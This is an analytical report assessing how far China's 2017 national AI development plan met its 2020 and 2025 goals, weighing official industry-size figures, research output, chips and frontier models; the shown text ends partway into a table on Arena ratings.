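# China's 2017 AI plan: how far its 2020 and 2025 goals were met

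## What the plan promised for 2020 and 2025

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan set national goals for artificial intelligence (AI) in China, with deadlines in 2020, 2025 and 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It is an administrative plan, not a law. The State Council sent it to every provincial government and ministry with a notice instructing them to implement it carefully (*A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, 2017). The first two deadlines have now passed, but for many of the goals, whether China met them depends on what the wording meant.

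At a press briefing on 21 July 2017, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, explained how the plan was drafted (State Council Information Office, 2017). In July 2016 a group of senior scientists and engineers had proposed a national AI research programme, and the leadership accepted the idea and ordered a wider plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning ministry) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote it with several hundred experts, including some from companies. The State Council and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, both approved it. The scientists had made their proposal four months after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Two professors who advised on the plan called that match a "Sputnik moment" (Ding, 2018, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*).

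The plan began by ranking China second in the world in scientific papers and invention patents, and first in voice and visual recognition, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project then at the think tank New America. The plan also listed what China lacked: major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, and enough top researchers. Li Meng gave reporters much the same list, and added that China was already in the world's first tier overall.

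### The goals and what would count as meeting them

The goals for 2020 and 2025 fall into three kinds, according to the evidence that could settle them.

| Kind of goal | By 2020 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts in yuan | Core AI industry over 150 billion; related industries over 1 trillion | Core AI industry over 400 billion; related industries over 5 trillion |
| Comparisons with the world | Overall technology and application "in step with globally advanced levels"; industry's competitiveness in "the first echelon internationally"; a number of the world's leading AI companies | "Major breakthroughs in basic theories"; "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level"; industry in "the global high-end value chain" |
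| Institutions | Initial technology standards and service systems; initial ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas" | "Initial establishment" of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems; capabilities to assess and control AI security |

By 2030 the core industry is to exceed 1 trillion yuan and related industries 10 trillion, with China "the world's primary AI innovation center".

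The plan's yuan targets would be met if a credible statistic passed the threshold by the deadline. The State Council did not specify which businesses make up the core industry, which count as related, or what the yuan amounts measure. The Chinese word for the quantity, 规模, means "scale". Ding translates it as gross output, which includes an industry's sales to other firms as well as to final buyers and so counts some of the same money twice. If a chip maker sells a 600-yuan chip to a camera maker, who builds it into a 1,000-yuan smart camera, gross output is 1,600 yuan. Value added, the measure behind GDP, is at most 1,000 yuan.

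How the core industry is defined matters just as much. Ding based his best guess on an earlier NDRC plan, which separated "core AI technologies", such as deep learning research, chips, sensors and computer vision, from eight other fields that included smart vehicles, wearables and robots. Under that definition, a robot maker belongs to the related industries. But at the July 2017 briefing, a reporter asked Li Meng what the emerging AI industries were, and his first group was the fields that AI itself had created, which included intelligent robots, intelligent vehicles, virtual reality and components for the Internet of Things. If the core industry includes those fields, the 150 billion yuan target is much easier to meet.

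How ambitious the 2020 target was also depends on the starting point. Ding used estimates from the research firm iiMedia, 10 billion yuan for 2016 and around 15 billion for 2017, and concluded that the target meant tenfold growth in three years, or more than doubling every year. Growing from 150 billion in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 would then take only about 22% a year. Ding warned that the State Council might have worked from a different figure, and there is some reason to think so. The 2016 "Internet Plus" AI plan (*“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*) already had a goal of an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan by 2018. That total covers AI applications and need not match the core industry, but officials who expected a market of that size in 2018 are unlikely to have seen 150 billion in 2020 as tenfold growth.

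The goals do not specify which technologies or countries to compare, or who would decide whether China was "in step with globally advanced levels". The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, a guide for research grants, describes a two-step strategy of running alongside and then leading, so "in step" presumably meant parity and not just a narrower gap. In 2018, Ding used proxies for hardware, data, research and commercial activity to roughly estimate that China had 17% of the world's AI capability and the United States had 33%. He called the measure a first cut, and it suggested that China had a long way to go in two years.

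Official sources are more confusing. The "Internet Plus" plan set the same goal of bringing technology and industry in step with the rest of the world, but with a deadline of 2018. Li Meng placed China in the first tier at a press conference one day after the State Council made "the first echelon" a goal for 2020. He was talking about Chinese AI in general, while the goal concerns the industry's competitiveness, but an official who wanted to declare the goal met could more or less have done so then.

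The 2025 goal of bringing "some technologies" to a world-leading level is similarly weak if China already led in voice and visual recognition in 2017, as the drafters believed. The goal of "major breakthroughs in basic theories" is harder, because the drafters had found China weak in basic theory. A reasonable test would be whether researchers outside China adopt the results and build on them, but the plan doesn't include that test.

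The plan's goals for institutions come closest to yes-or-no questions, since a regulation either exists or it doesn't. The 2020 goal is modest. Its wording includes "initially" and "in some areas," so one published set of ethical principles and a few rules would arguably meet it. The 2025 goal drops "in some areas" and adds "laws." In China only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass national laws, and the State Council did not specify whether it meant one general AI law or AI clauses in several. A later part of the plan lists subjects to study or regulate, including civil and criminal liability, privacy, accountability, and safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots, but gives no dates. The capability to assess and control AI security (the Chinese word, 安全, also covers safety) is the hardest item to judge, because a government can write an assessment rule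 without being able to assess very much.

The plan also aimed for AI to become "a new important economic growth point" by 2020 and the "main driving force" of industrial upgrading by 2025. Nobody could test whether these aims were met without separating AI's contribution from everything else in the Chinese economy.

### Who was to check

The plan's final part called for a new AI Plan Implementation Office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry the work forward, and a committee of experts to advise on strategy and assess major policy decisions. It also required officials to set up "annual assessment and intermediate evaluation", but did not explicitly assign either body to measure progress towards the goals. The plan has no list of indicators and no commitment to publish results.

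China soon set up both bodies. Fifteen other agencies joined the ministry in the office, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). The committee had 27 members, most of them academics and five from industry, according to *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

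*Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) compares the strategies of twelve countries and puts China, with Australia, Chile and the United States, among those that neither use indicators nor plan to. It wrongly says that the Chinese document has no quantitative metrics, since the plan sets targets in yuan. The plan also calls for an annual assessment, which is a form of monitoring. But the paper is right that the plan lacks a set of indicators for tracking progress. Argentina's strategy, by comparison, has more than 70 indicators.

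The Chinese science ministry has written precise indicators for single research projects under the plan, but there seem to be no equivalent indicators for the plan itself. *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, a draft of the ministry's 2020 grant guide, required a project on brain-inspired neural networks to produce a model with at least millions of neurons and to cut the labelled data it needed by an order of magnitude.

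Nobody inside or outside the Chinese government appears to have published a review of the whole plan. The annual assessments may well have taken place, but if so, they have stayed internal. Chinese academics do evaluate AI policy. Zang, Ding and Li, for instance, scored the text of national and provincial policies on their aims, tools and strength in *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China’s Artificial Intelligence Policies*, but they did not assess whether the goals were met.

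### Product targets for 2020

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set the numerical product targets that the State Council had left out. Its action plan for 2018–2020, dated December 2017 and available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), covers chips, sensors, and consumer and industrial goods. Chinese speech recognition was to reach 96% average accuracy, and translation between Chinese and English more than 85%. Face recognition in complex moving scenes was to be right more than 90% of the time. Smart TVs were to make up more than 90% of the market. According to Ding, MIIT brought in 30 leading companies to help develop the indicators, so some of the firms that had to meet the targets probably helped set them.

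MIIT's 2020 target for medical imaging was that the best Chinese diagnostic system would detect more than 95% of common diseases of the brain, lung, eye, bone, breast and cardiovascular system, with a false negative rate below 1% and a false positive rate below 5%. A false negative is a case that the system misses. By the usual definitions, a false negative rate below 1% already implies detection above 99%, so the 95% must measure something else, which MIIT did not explain. MIIT also did not specify a set of test images, which matters because a system can be far more accurate on clean images from one hospital than on images from routine practice at another.

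In 2018 MIIT turned the action plan into a list of tasks in 16 areas and invited companies to apply to take them on. The first task in CSET's English translation of the list, *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation*, was for cars to reach conditional automated driving by 2020, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions while a person stays ready to take over. The action plan had aimed for a platform to support "highly autonomous driving", which is one level higher. In the task list, only the new standards had to support that higher level. The task also includes "application demonstrations" of the vehicle platform but sets no number of cars or kilometres, so a working demonstration might have been enough.

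The outcome of these two targets is mostly unknown. MIIT has apparently never released results against its 2020 numbers, though it went on to run new rounds of the same scheme. A guide for applicants, *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, sets new targets for 2023, and MIIT's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) bars projects that won an earlier round from entering again. Some lists of winners are public. One for medical AI, *人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜优胜单位名单*, with project numbers from 2024, lists each product and its lead organisation but not its accuracy. Its entries include software that finds aneurysms in CT scans, polyps in endoscopy images and signs of a clot in the lung. Each of these deals with one condition, while the 2020 target described a single system for common diseases in six parts of the body. Chinese firms clearly did build diagnostic software, but whether any of it met MIIT's three percentages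 by the end of 2020 is unknown. No result for the driving target is public.

MIIT's action plan also listed creating a statistics system for the AI industry among its tasks. The State Council had set its yuan targets nearly five months earlier, when it seems no official data series existed to measure them.

### Early readings of the plan

In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), the plan's translators disagreed about how seriously to take it. Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, thought the plan was more like a letter to Santa than a moonshot, because it lacked a single clear objective and included some phrases only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. That would explain some of the vague wording. He still expected considerable resources to follow. Elsa Kania took the plan more seriously, seeing its detail and funding as signs of a sustained effort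 that could take China past the United States.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster read the plan as an attempt by a declining science ministry to stay relevant, and they expected private companies, which had the data and could pay for the talent, to take the lead. New America published a fuller version of that argument in February 2018, noting that earlier government drives on the Internet of Things and big data had petered out. It also cited the AI "national team", to which the government had just named four companies. Each was given a field it was already working in: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and voice recognition for iFlytek. On this view, even a goal that China clearly met is weak evidence that the plan worked, because much of the progress would have come without it.

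## Industry size: the official figures and what they count

By the official count, China's core AI industry reached its 2025 target of 400 billion yuan three years early. In June 2022 Xiao Yaqing, then the head of MIIT, told a conference in Tianjin that the industry had passed that size, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). An MIIT official put it above 500 billion yuan the following February, as Global Times' *Nation’s AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year* (2023) reported. In March 2026 Li Lecheng, the minister by then, announced a 2025 figure of over 1.2 trillion yuan, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already exceeds the 1 trillion yuan that the State Council wanted by 2030.

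The ministry's earliest figures are far lower. One vice-minister gave 51 billion yuan for 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). Another gave 77 billion yuan for the first half of 2020, according to China Daily's *China at the forefront of AI adoption* (2020). The newest statement, in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), repeats the amount already given for 2025 but gives a higher number of companies.

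| Date of MIIT's statement | Core AI industry, billion yuan | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 51 (for 2019) | over 2,600 |
| November 2020 | 77 (for the first half of 2020) | over 260, probably a misprint for 2,600 |
| June 2022 | over 400 | over 3,000 |
| February 2023 | over 500 | nearly 4,000 |
| March 2026 | over 1,200 (for 2025) | over 6,200 |
| December 2026 | over 1,200 | over 6,600 |

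Between the first and third rows, the industry's reported size grew about eightfold, while the number of companies grew by about 15%. If the figures counted the same things, the average AI company would have grown from roughly 20 million yuan to more than 130 million in two and a half years, before the release of ChatGPT. It's much more likely that MIIT began counting more things, though it doesn't seem to have announced a change. In February 2023 the ministry treated the figures as one series, putting the sector's growth from 2019 to 2022 at 700%, which would take 51 billion yuan to 408 billion.

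Local targets support the same conclusion. Shanghai's AI plan of December 2021 set a 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for the city's AI industry, the same amount that the State Council had set for the whole country.

### Whether China met the 2020 target

CAICT put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% from the year before, according to Xinhua (2021). That growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times MIIT's figure for the same year, even though CAICT is MIIT's own research institute. On CAICT's count, China had passed the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan by 2019 at the latest.

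The growth rates also conflict. MIIT's figure of 77 billion for half of 2020 is 50% more than its figure for all of 2019, while CAICT found growth of 15.1% over the full year. MIIT and CAICT are very unlikely to be counting the same set of businesses.

MIIT's narrower count leaves it unclear whether the industry met the 2020 goal of 150 billion yuan. If the 77 billion yuan figure was revenue for the first half of 2020, and the second half matched it, the full-year total would be 154 billion, just over the goal. A full-year figure on the same basis would show whether the goal was met, but none seems to be public.

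A third count, by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, put China's AI market at $6.27 billion in 2020, according to Xinhua's *China to become major impetus to global AI market growth* (2020). That is roughly 43 billion yuan, less than a third of the target. A market estimate normally measures what buyers in a country spend, so it can leave out exports, and it depends heavily on which products the analysts include.

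Estimates from the Chinese research firm iResearch fall somewhere in the middle. iResearch (2019) expected AI to bring in nearly 57 billion yuan in 2019, close to MIIT's number. Its later report, *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022), put the 2021 figure at nearly 200 billion, about half the figure the minister announced five months later. Based on these two estimates, the 2020 figure could be above or below 150 billion.

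A 2025 iiMedia page on smart hardware gives 150 billion yuan for 2020 and forecasts 400 billion for 2025. Both numbers are identical to the plan's targets, so they look copied rather than measured and are best ignored.

China therefore met the 2020 target on the broad definition officials use today. The result was close on the definition MIIT appears to have used at the time, and it is uncertain whether China met the target on that basis.

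### What the 1.2 trillion yuan contains

The official figure for 2025 began as a forecast that CAICT published in mid-December, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). Twelve days later, the figure given at an MIIT conference was only "exceeding 1 trillion yuan", as Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025) reported. CAICT's January report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), presented the amounts for both 2024 and 2025 as CAICT's own estimates. The minister was therefore quoting a research institute's estimate, which is weaker evidence than a national survey of companies.

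CAICT publishes a breakdown, which is the most useful evidence on what the total means. For 2024, TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) lists revenue of 309.9 billion yuan for infrastructure, 31.5 billion for models and frameworks, and 566.5 billion for applications. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports that these grew by 59%, 189% and 22% in 2025. Applying these growth rates to the 2024 figures gives about 493, 91 and 691 billion yuan, or 1.275 trillion in total. That is 40% more than in 2024, which matches CAICT's growth rate, so CAICT probably used the same definition in both years.

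The same arithmetic makes it possible to try narrower definitions against the target of 400 billion.

| What counts as the core AI industry | 2025, billion yuan | Over 400 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Models and frameworks only | about 91 | No |
| Models, frameworks and infrastructure | about 584 | Yes |
| All of the above plus applications (CAICT's total) | about 1,275 | Yes |

Applications make up more than half of CAICT's total, and TechNode attributes that layer's growth to AI-powered smartphones and computers and to connected vehicles. The total depends heavily on whether CAICT counts the whole price of an AI phone or only the part that AI adds, and neither published breakdown makes this clear. According to MIIT's latest statement, shipments of "intelligent terminals", which include such phones and computers, exceeded 100 million in the first half of 2026. At an assumed 3,000 yuan each,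 100 million devices would be worth 300 billion yuan.

But China meets the 2025 target even without counting phones. Excluding all applications, the industry comes to about 341 billion yuan in 2024 and would have passed the 400 billion target in 2025, at 584 billion. China misses the target only under a definition that also excludes infrastructure, which supplies the computing power.

IDC, again the exception, expected AI-related IT spending in China to reach about $38 billion in 2025, or roughly 270 billion yuan. This forecast is a poor test of the target because it measures buyers' spending rather than Chinese producers' revenue, but it suggests how much of the official total falls outside IDC's definition of AI-related IT spending.

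The figures for years before 2025 are less consistent. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) put the industry at 578.4 billion yuan in 2023, up 13.9%, while *Data becomes the commanding height of AI competition in China* (CGTN, 2024) gave the same total but 18% growth. CAICT's later figures imply about 730 billion yuan for 2023.

For 2024, CAICT put the industry at 900 billion yuan. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another institute under MIIT, put it at "over 700 billion", Global Times (2025) reported. The Beijing city government seems to have used the lower figure too. In *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025), it valued the capital's core AI industries at nearly 350 billion yuan and called this half of the national total. Part of the apparent doubling from 578.4 billion in 2023 to 1.2 trillion in 2025 comes from a change of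 source. Still, all of these national figures are above 400 billion.

### The 4.77 trillion yuan from a second institute

In April 2026 CCID published a figure four times as large as the 1.2 trillion yuan that MIIT's minister had given a month earlier. Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, reported that revenue in the "AI core sector" had risen from 2.0 trillion yuan in 2023 to 4.77 trillion in 2025. CCID's Chinese term refers to a category of its own, the "core industries of the smart economy", though an English reader would take the "AI core sector" to be the industry the minister had described.

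Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *聚焦智能经济新形态* how CCID calculated the total. CCID took 91 classes from the national list of industries, in 12 fields that make smart products or provide smart services. It then sorted the fields into five levels of "intelligence" and multiplied each field's revenue by a coefficient for its level. A field with revenue of 1 trillion yuan and a coefficient of 0.3, for example, adds 300 billion yuan to the total. The article doesn't give the actual coefficients, and the total depends almost entirely on them. Products make up 3.19 trillion yuan of the total and services 1.58 trillion.

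Both institutes count revenue and include hardware. Their figures differ because they include different amounts of manufacturing and credit different shares of each product to AI. On the second point, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that most of the economic value they measured still rests on older rule-based algorithms, and that products built on large models and AI agents still lack business models that work at scale.

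CCID's other estimates are another reason for caution. In January 2024, its consulting arm forecast that the AI industry would reach 1.73 trillion yuan by 2035 (Fan, 2024, *China AI industry to see scale reach over $240b*), but CCID's figure for the smart economy's core was already higher than that in 2023. In December 2023, CCID estimated that the market for generative AI alone would exceed 10 trillion yuan that year (Global Times, 2023, *China's generative AI market to exceed $1.4t in 2023*). That would be about 8% of China's GDP, although the technology had reached the mass market only about a year earlier.

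Value added would be a stricter measure than revenue because it avoids the double counting. No official value-added figure for AI seems to exist, but the wider digital industry allows a rough estimate. CCID's 4.77 trillion yuan was 13.7% of all digital industry revenue, so that revenue was about 35 trillion. The value added of the core digital industries was 14.09 trillion in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). That is about 40% of revenue, although the years differ and the two bodies may define the industries differently. Applying that ratio to CAICT's 1.275 trillion gives about 510 billion yuan. The core industry would exceed 400 billion if value added were more than 31% of revenue. That seems likely but isn't certain, since phone and computer makers buy most of what goes into their products from suppliers.

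### Attempts at a proper definition

Chinese statisticians Peng, Peng and Chen (2022) wrote in *Research on Statistics and Accounting of Artificial Intelligence* that neither China nor any other country had a unified standard for measuring AI, and that official statistics had fallen behind the industry. In 2026, CAICT was leading work on two industry standards, one to define the AI sector and one to identify AI companies, so the definition was still in draft when the 2025 deadline passed.

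The most detailed public proposal is *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026), a conference paper with one author from the National Bureau of Statistics' research institute. It divides the core industry into computing power, data services, algorithm models and intelligent terminals, and measures it by operating revenue. It counts every company in the industries it lists. Companies in other industries can also be counted if their stated business contains one of 110 keywords and a government department confirms that they do AI work.

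The list, which the appendix gives for Zhejiang province, is very broad. It includes chip design and manufacturing, computer manufacturing, internet access, online search, digital content for games and animation, and platforms for everyday services. All of a laptop factory's revenue would count towards the core AI industry, whether or not its laptops run any AI. The keywords include "computer", "database" and "blockchain".

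Zhu and colleagues tried the method on one unnamed region. Revenue there grew by 11.6% in 2024, less than half of CAICT's national rate of 24%, and total profit fell by 2.1%. The computing power businesses lost money. One region's results can't be assumed to hold for the whole country, but a broad definition can evidently increase an industry's measured size while lowering its measured growth, because it includes many mature businesses.

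### Related industries: no official count

No ministry appears to have published a figure for the size of AI-related industries in 2020 or 2025, when the targets were 1 trillion and 5 trillion yuan. Zhu and colleagues exclude what they call the AI application industry, the wide use of AI across other fields, but would add it to the statistics "when conditions mature".

In March 2026, Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, said that AI-related industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). This forecast repeats the plan's own target for 2030 and includes no baseline from which to calculate the industries' size in 2025.

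The target for related industries can't be judged for 2020 or 2025. CCID's total of 4.77 trillion yuan is just short of the 5 trillion target, but CCID defined that total as core industries, and slightly different coefficients would have put it above 5 trillion.

### AI as the "main driving force"

MIIT's main evidence on industrial upgrading is the share of manufacturers that have adopted AI. Li Lecheng said in March 2026 that more than 30% of manufacturers with an annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had done so by the end of 2025. The announcement didn't define adoption, so a mill with one camera that checks cloth for faults may count the same as a factory that plans its whole production with AI. The biggest manufacturers probably adopted first, however, so the adopters could account for much more than 30% of production.

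CAICT's January report gives examples of what adoption can achieve. One home-appliance company used AI to choose the settings for 85 injection-moulding machines and raised their overall effectiveness by 30%. A steelmaker fed data from a hot-rolling line into a predictive model, and within months the model could forecast how far the steel would spread to within two millimetres with 83% accuracy. CAICT picked these cases as successes and didn't name the companies. It also found that AI use was much further along in electronics, consumer goods and carmaking than in raw materials.

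About 15% of Chinese companies had adopted generative AI in 2023, according to the report that Yan covered. IDC found that companies across the Asia-Pacific region ran an average of 17.9 generative AI trials each in 2025 and took 34.5% of them into production. About 37% of the services in production met their targets, or roughly one for every eight trials.

The timing of government policy also suggests that AI had not become the main force behind industrial upgrading by the 2025 deadline. MIIT and seven other agencies drew up a special programme for AI in factories on 25 December 2025 and published it in January, according to CSET's translation of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Officials would have had less need for such a programme six days before the deadline if they had thought AI already played that role. CCID's researchers placed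 China's smart economy in its first stage, in which companies use AI as a tool for single tasks. In 2023 an MIIT official had called AI "an important driving force" of upgrading, which is a weaker claim than the plan's. China very probably missed this goal, although adoption rates cannot prove it.

### How much credit the plan deserves

CCID credited the growth to 2024 to policy support and market demand together, without trying to separate them.

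Old forecasts offer a crude way to do so. In early 2023 CCID expected the core industry to exceed 600 billion yuan in 2026. The plan was more than five years old by then, and CCID, as a government institute, knew what the state was spending and what it intended to do. Yet CAICT's total for 2025 was twice as large. Some of the difference must come from different definitions of the industry. Much of the rest probably comes from the boom in large language models, which few people had foreseen. Liu Gang, an economist whose institute also put the industry at 578.4 billion yuan in 2023, told the Global Times that these models had given the whole economy a strong boost since 2022.

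The boom was worldwide. In CAICT's breakdown, revenue from AI infrastructure in China grew by 59% in 2025. CAICT's January report cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that capital spending by eleven large cloud companies around the world would grow by 56% that year. Because the two rates are so close, the worldwide boom could explain China's growth without the national plan, though state support may have helped China keep up while American export controls limited its access to chips.

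The earlier targets differ because they came before the boom. In January 2021, iResearch already expected China's AI industry to pass 450 billion yuan by 2025. By that forecast, China was on course to meet the 400 billion yuan target without ChatGPT or anything like it. The plan could have contributed to that growth, as could the private companies that New America's analysts had expected to take the lead.

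State programmes outside the plan also affect the totals. IDC says a national project to place data centres in western China, where power is cheap, has helped Chinese companies price their AI models below foreign ones. It also found that shipments of smartwatches and fitness bands rose by 20.8% in 2025, mainly because of government subsidies for shoppers and promotions by online platforms. Zhu and colleagues count wearable devices as part of the core AI industry, so by their definition a subsidy meant to raise consumer spending would show up as growth in that industry.

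Comparing places that received special support with places that didn't would be a better test, but it could still mislead. If the state puts AI funds and pilot zones where the industry is already strong, those places will outgrow the rest even if the support has no effect. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong account for more than 80% of the industry, according to CAICT, and they are also among China's largest and richest regional economies, with many of its technology companies.

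## Research, frontier models and chips

By the end of 2025, the best Chinese language models were close to the best American ones, and China led the world in AI papers and patents. This was enough to meet the 2025 goal of bringing "some technologies and applications" to a world-leading level. China did less well on the other technology goals. In 2020 it was probably not "in step with globally advanced levels" overall. Its best candidate for a breakthrough in basic theory is arguably engineering rather than theory, and its chips were still well behind at the end of 2025.

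### In step by 2020?

The 2020 chip targets are the easiest to check because they are numerical. MIIT's 2018 task list called for a data-centre chip that could do 128 trillion operations a second (128 TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, and deliver more than 1 TFLOPS per watt.

Huawei launched its Ascend 910 in August 2019, well before the deadline. According to Huawei (2019), the chip reached 256 TFLOPS, twice the target speed, and drew at most 310 watts. Its efficiency at maximum power was therefore 0.83 TFLOPS per watt, about 17% below the target. MIIT didn't specify whether to measure efficiency at maximum or typical power, so the shortfall is debatable.

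When MIIT first set the targets in December 2017, Nvidia rated its best training chip, the V100, at 125 TFLOPS and 300 watts. The speed target therefore meant matching a product already on sale. The efficiency target was much harder, and even Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, reached only 0.78 TFLOPS per watt. Huawei's chip had rated specifications comparable to those of the best chips in the world.

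Huawei designed the Ascend 910 but couldn't manufacture it. The chip was made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. The United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist three months before the chip's launch, where Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company was used to the restrictions and thought they were unlikely to end, Fortune (2019) reported. In September 2020 a tougher American rule forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, so by the deadline China had a competitive chip design but no longer had access to the factory that made it.

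MIIT appears to have lowered its next target for training chips. Its guide for applicants, *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, again asked for 128 TFLOPS, this time by 2023, and allowed a typical power of up to 400 watts. That is 0.32 TFLOPS per watt, less than a third of the 2020 target. MIIT tightened its target for chips that only run trained models, asking for the same speed within 75 watts. It didn't explain either change, but a lower efficiency target for training chips would make sense if Chinese factories now had to produce them.

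Outside chips, China seems to have been behind the United States. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, researchers in the United States contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, and researchers in China contributed to 33.

The gap was wider in language models. On Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000, Fortune (2026) reported. A 300-point gap means people would prefer GPT-4's answer about 85% of the time. This is imperfect evidence about 2020, partly because OpenAI was ahead of everyone in early 2023, when Google's best model scored only 1,117. Still, it seems unlikely that China had drawn level in 2020 and then fallen so far behind. China was strong in speech and face recognition, but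 the goal covered technology and application "overall", and China probably missed it.

### Papers and patents

The 2017 plan ranked China second in the world in papers and patents. Stanford HAI now ranks China first in both, though the United States leads on most measures of influence.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
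| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of citations to AI patents granted in 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |

China's share of citations was 1.16 times its share of publications, while the United States' was 1.73 times, so an average American publication attracted roughly 50% more citations than an average Chinese one. These figures are rough because Stanford HAI covers only work in English and couldn't assign 39% of the publications to any country.

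China is catching up with the United States fastest in the most-cited papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the American count fell from 64 to 46, while China's rose from 33 to 41, with almost all of the increase in the last year. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If at least six of those had no author from mainland China, the combined total for China and Hong Kong would exceed the American one.

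The gap between volume and influence is much wider for patents. About 44% of Chinese AI patents remain uncited, compared with 19% of American ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to China because the citation totals go back to 2010, and many Chinese patents are too recent to have collected many citations. Inventors everywhere also mostly cite patents from their own country. Stanford HAI found that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less.

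None of this shows whether China met the goal of "major breakthroughs in basic theories", because a country could produce thousands of well-cited papers that improve existing methods without changing how anyone understands the field.

### DeepSeek and the goal of a theoretical breakthrough

The strongest candidate is the work of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

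In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and a set of rules scores each answer. Suppose it tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so a right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive values and less likely to produce the others. The older standard method needs a second neural network, called a critic, to estimate the model's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computing power and memory.

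This arguably counts as a breakthrough by the test of whether foreign researchers adopt a result and build on it. DeepSeek published the method and released R1's weights, and researchers outside China began using the method. The American institute Ai2, for example, built the reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 models on GRPO. The plan also lists deep reinforcement learning among the basic theories to study, so its drafters evidently meant "theory" to include methods.

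The case against begins with OpenAI's release of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, before R1 appeared. OpenAI kept most of the details secret, so DeepSeek had to work out its own training method, but o1 had already shown that the approach could work. GRPO also simplifies a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. It made training cheaper but did little to explain why reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

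After R1's release, American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value, according to Stanford HAI. Investors were reacting to the prospect of cheaper AI, which has little to do with theory.

China probably missed this goal if "basic theory" is given its ordinary meaning. If influential training methods count, DeepSeek could reasonably be credited with one breakthrough, although the goal was "breakthroughs".

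### What the 2.7% gap means

Stanford HAI's most quoted comparison of American and Chinese models is a 2.7% gap between the top models' Arena ratings in March 2026. The top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

The percentage gap means very little because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so only the difference in points between two models matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink that percentage to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

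At a lead of 39 points, people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside. On this kind of scale, the stronger model's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is its lead in points. For d = 39, this gives 0.556.

| Date | Top American model | Top Chinese model | Expected American wins |
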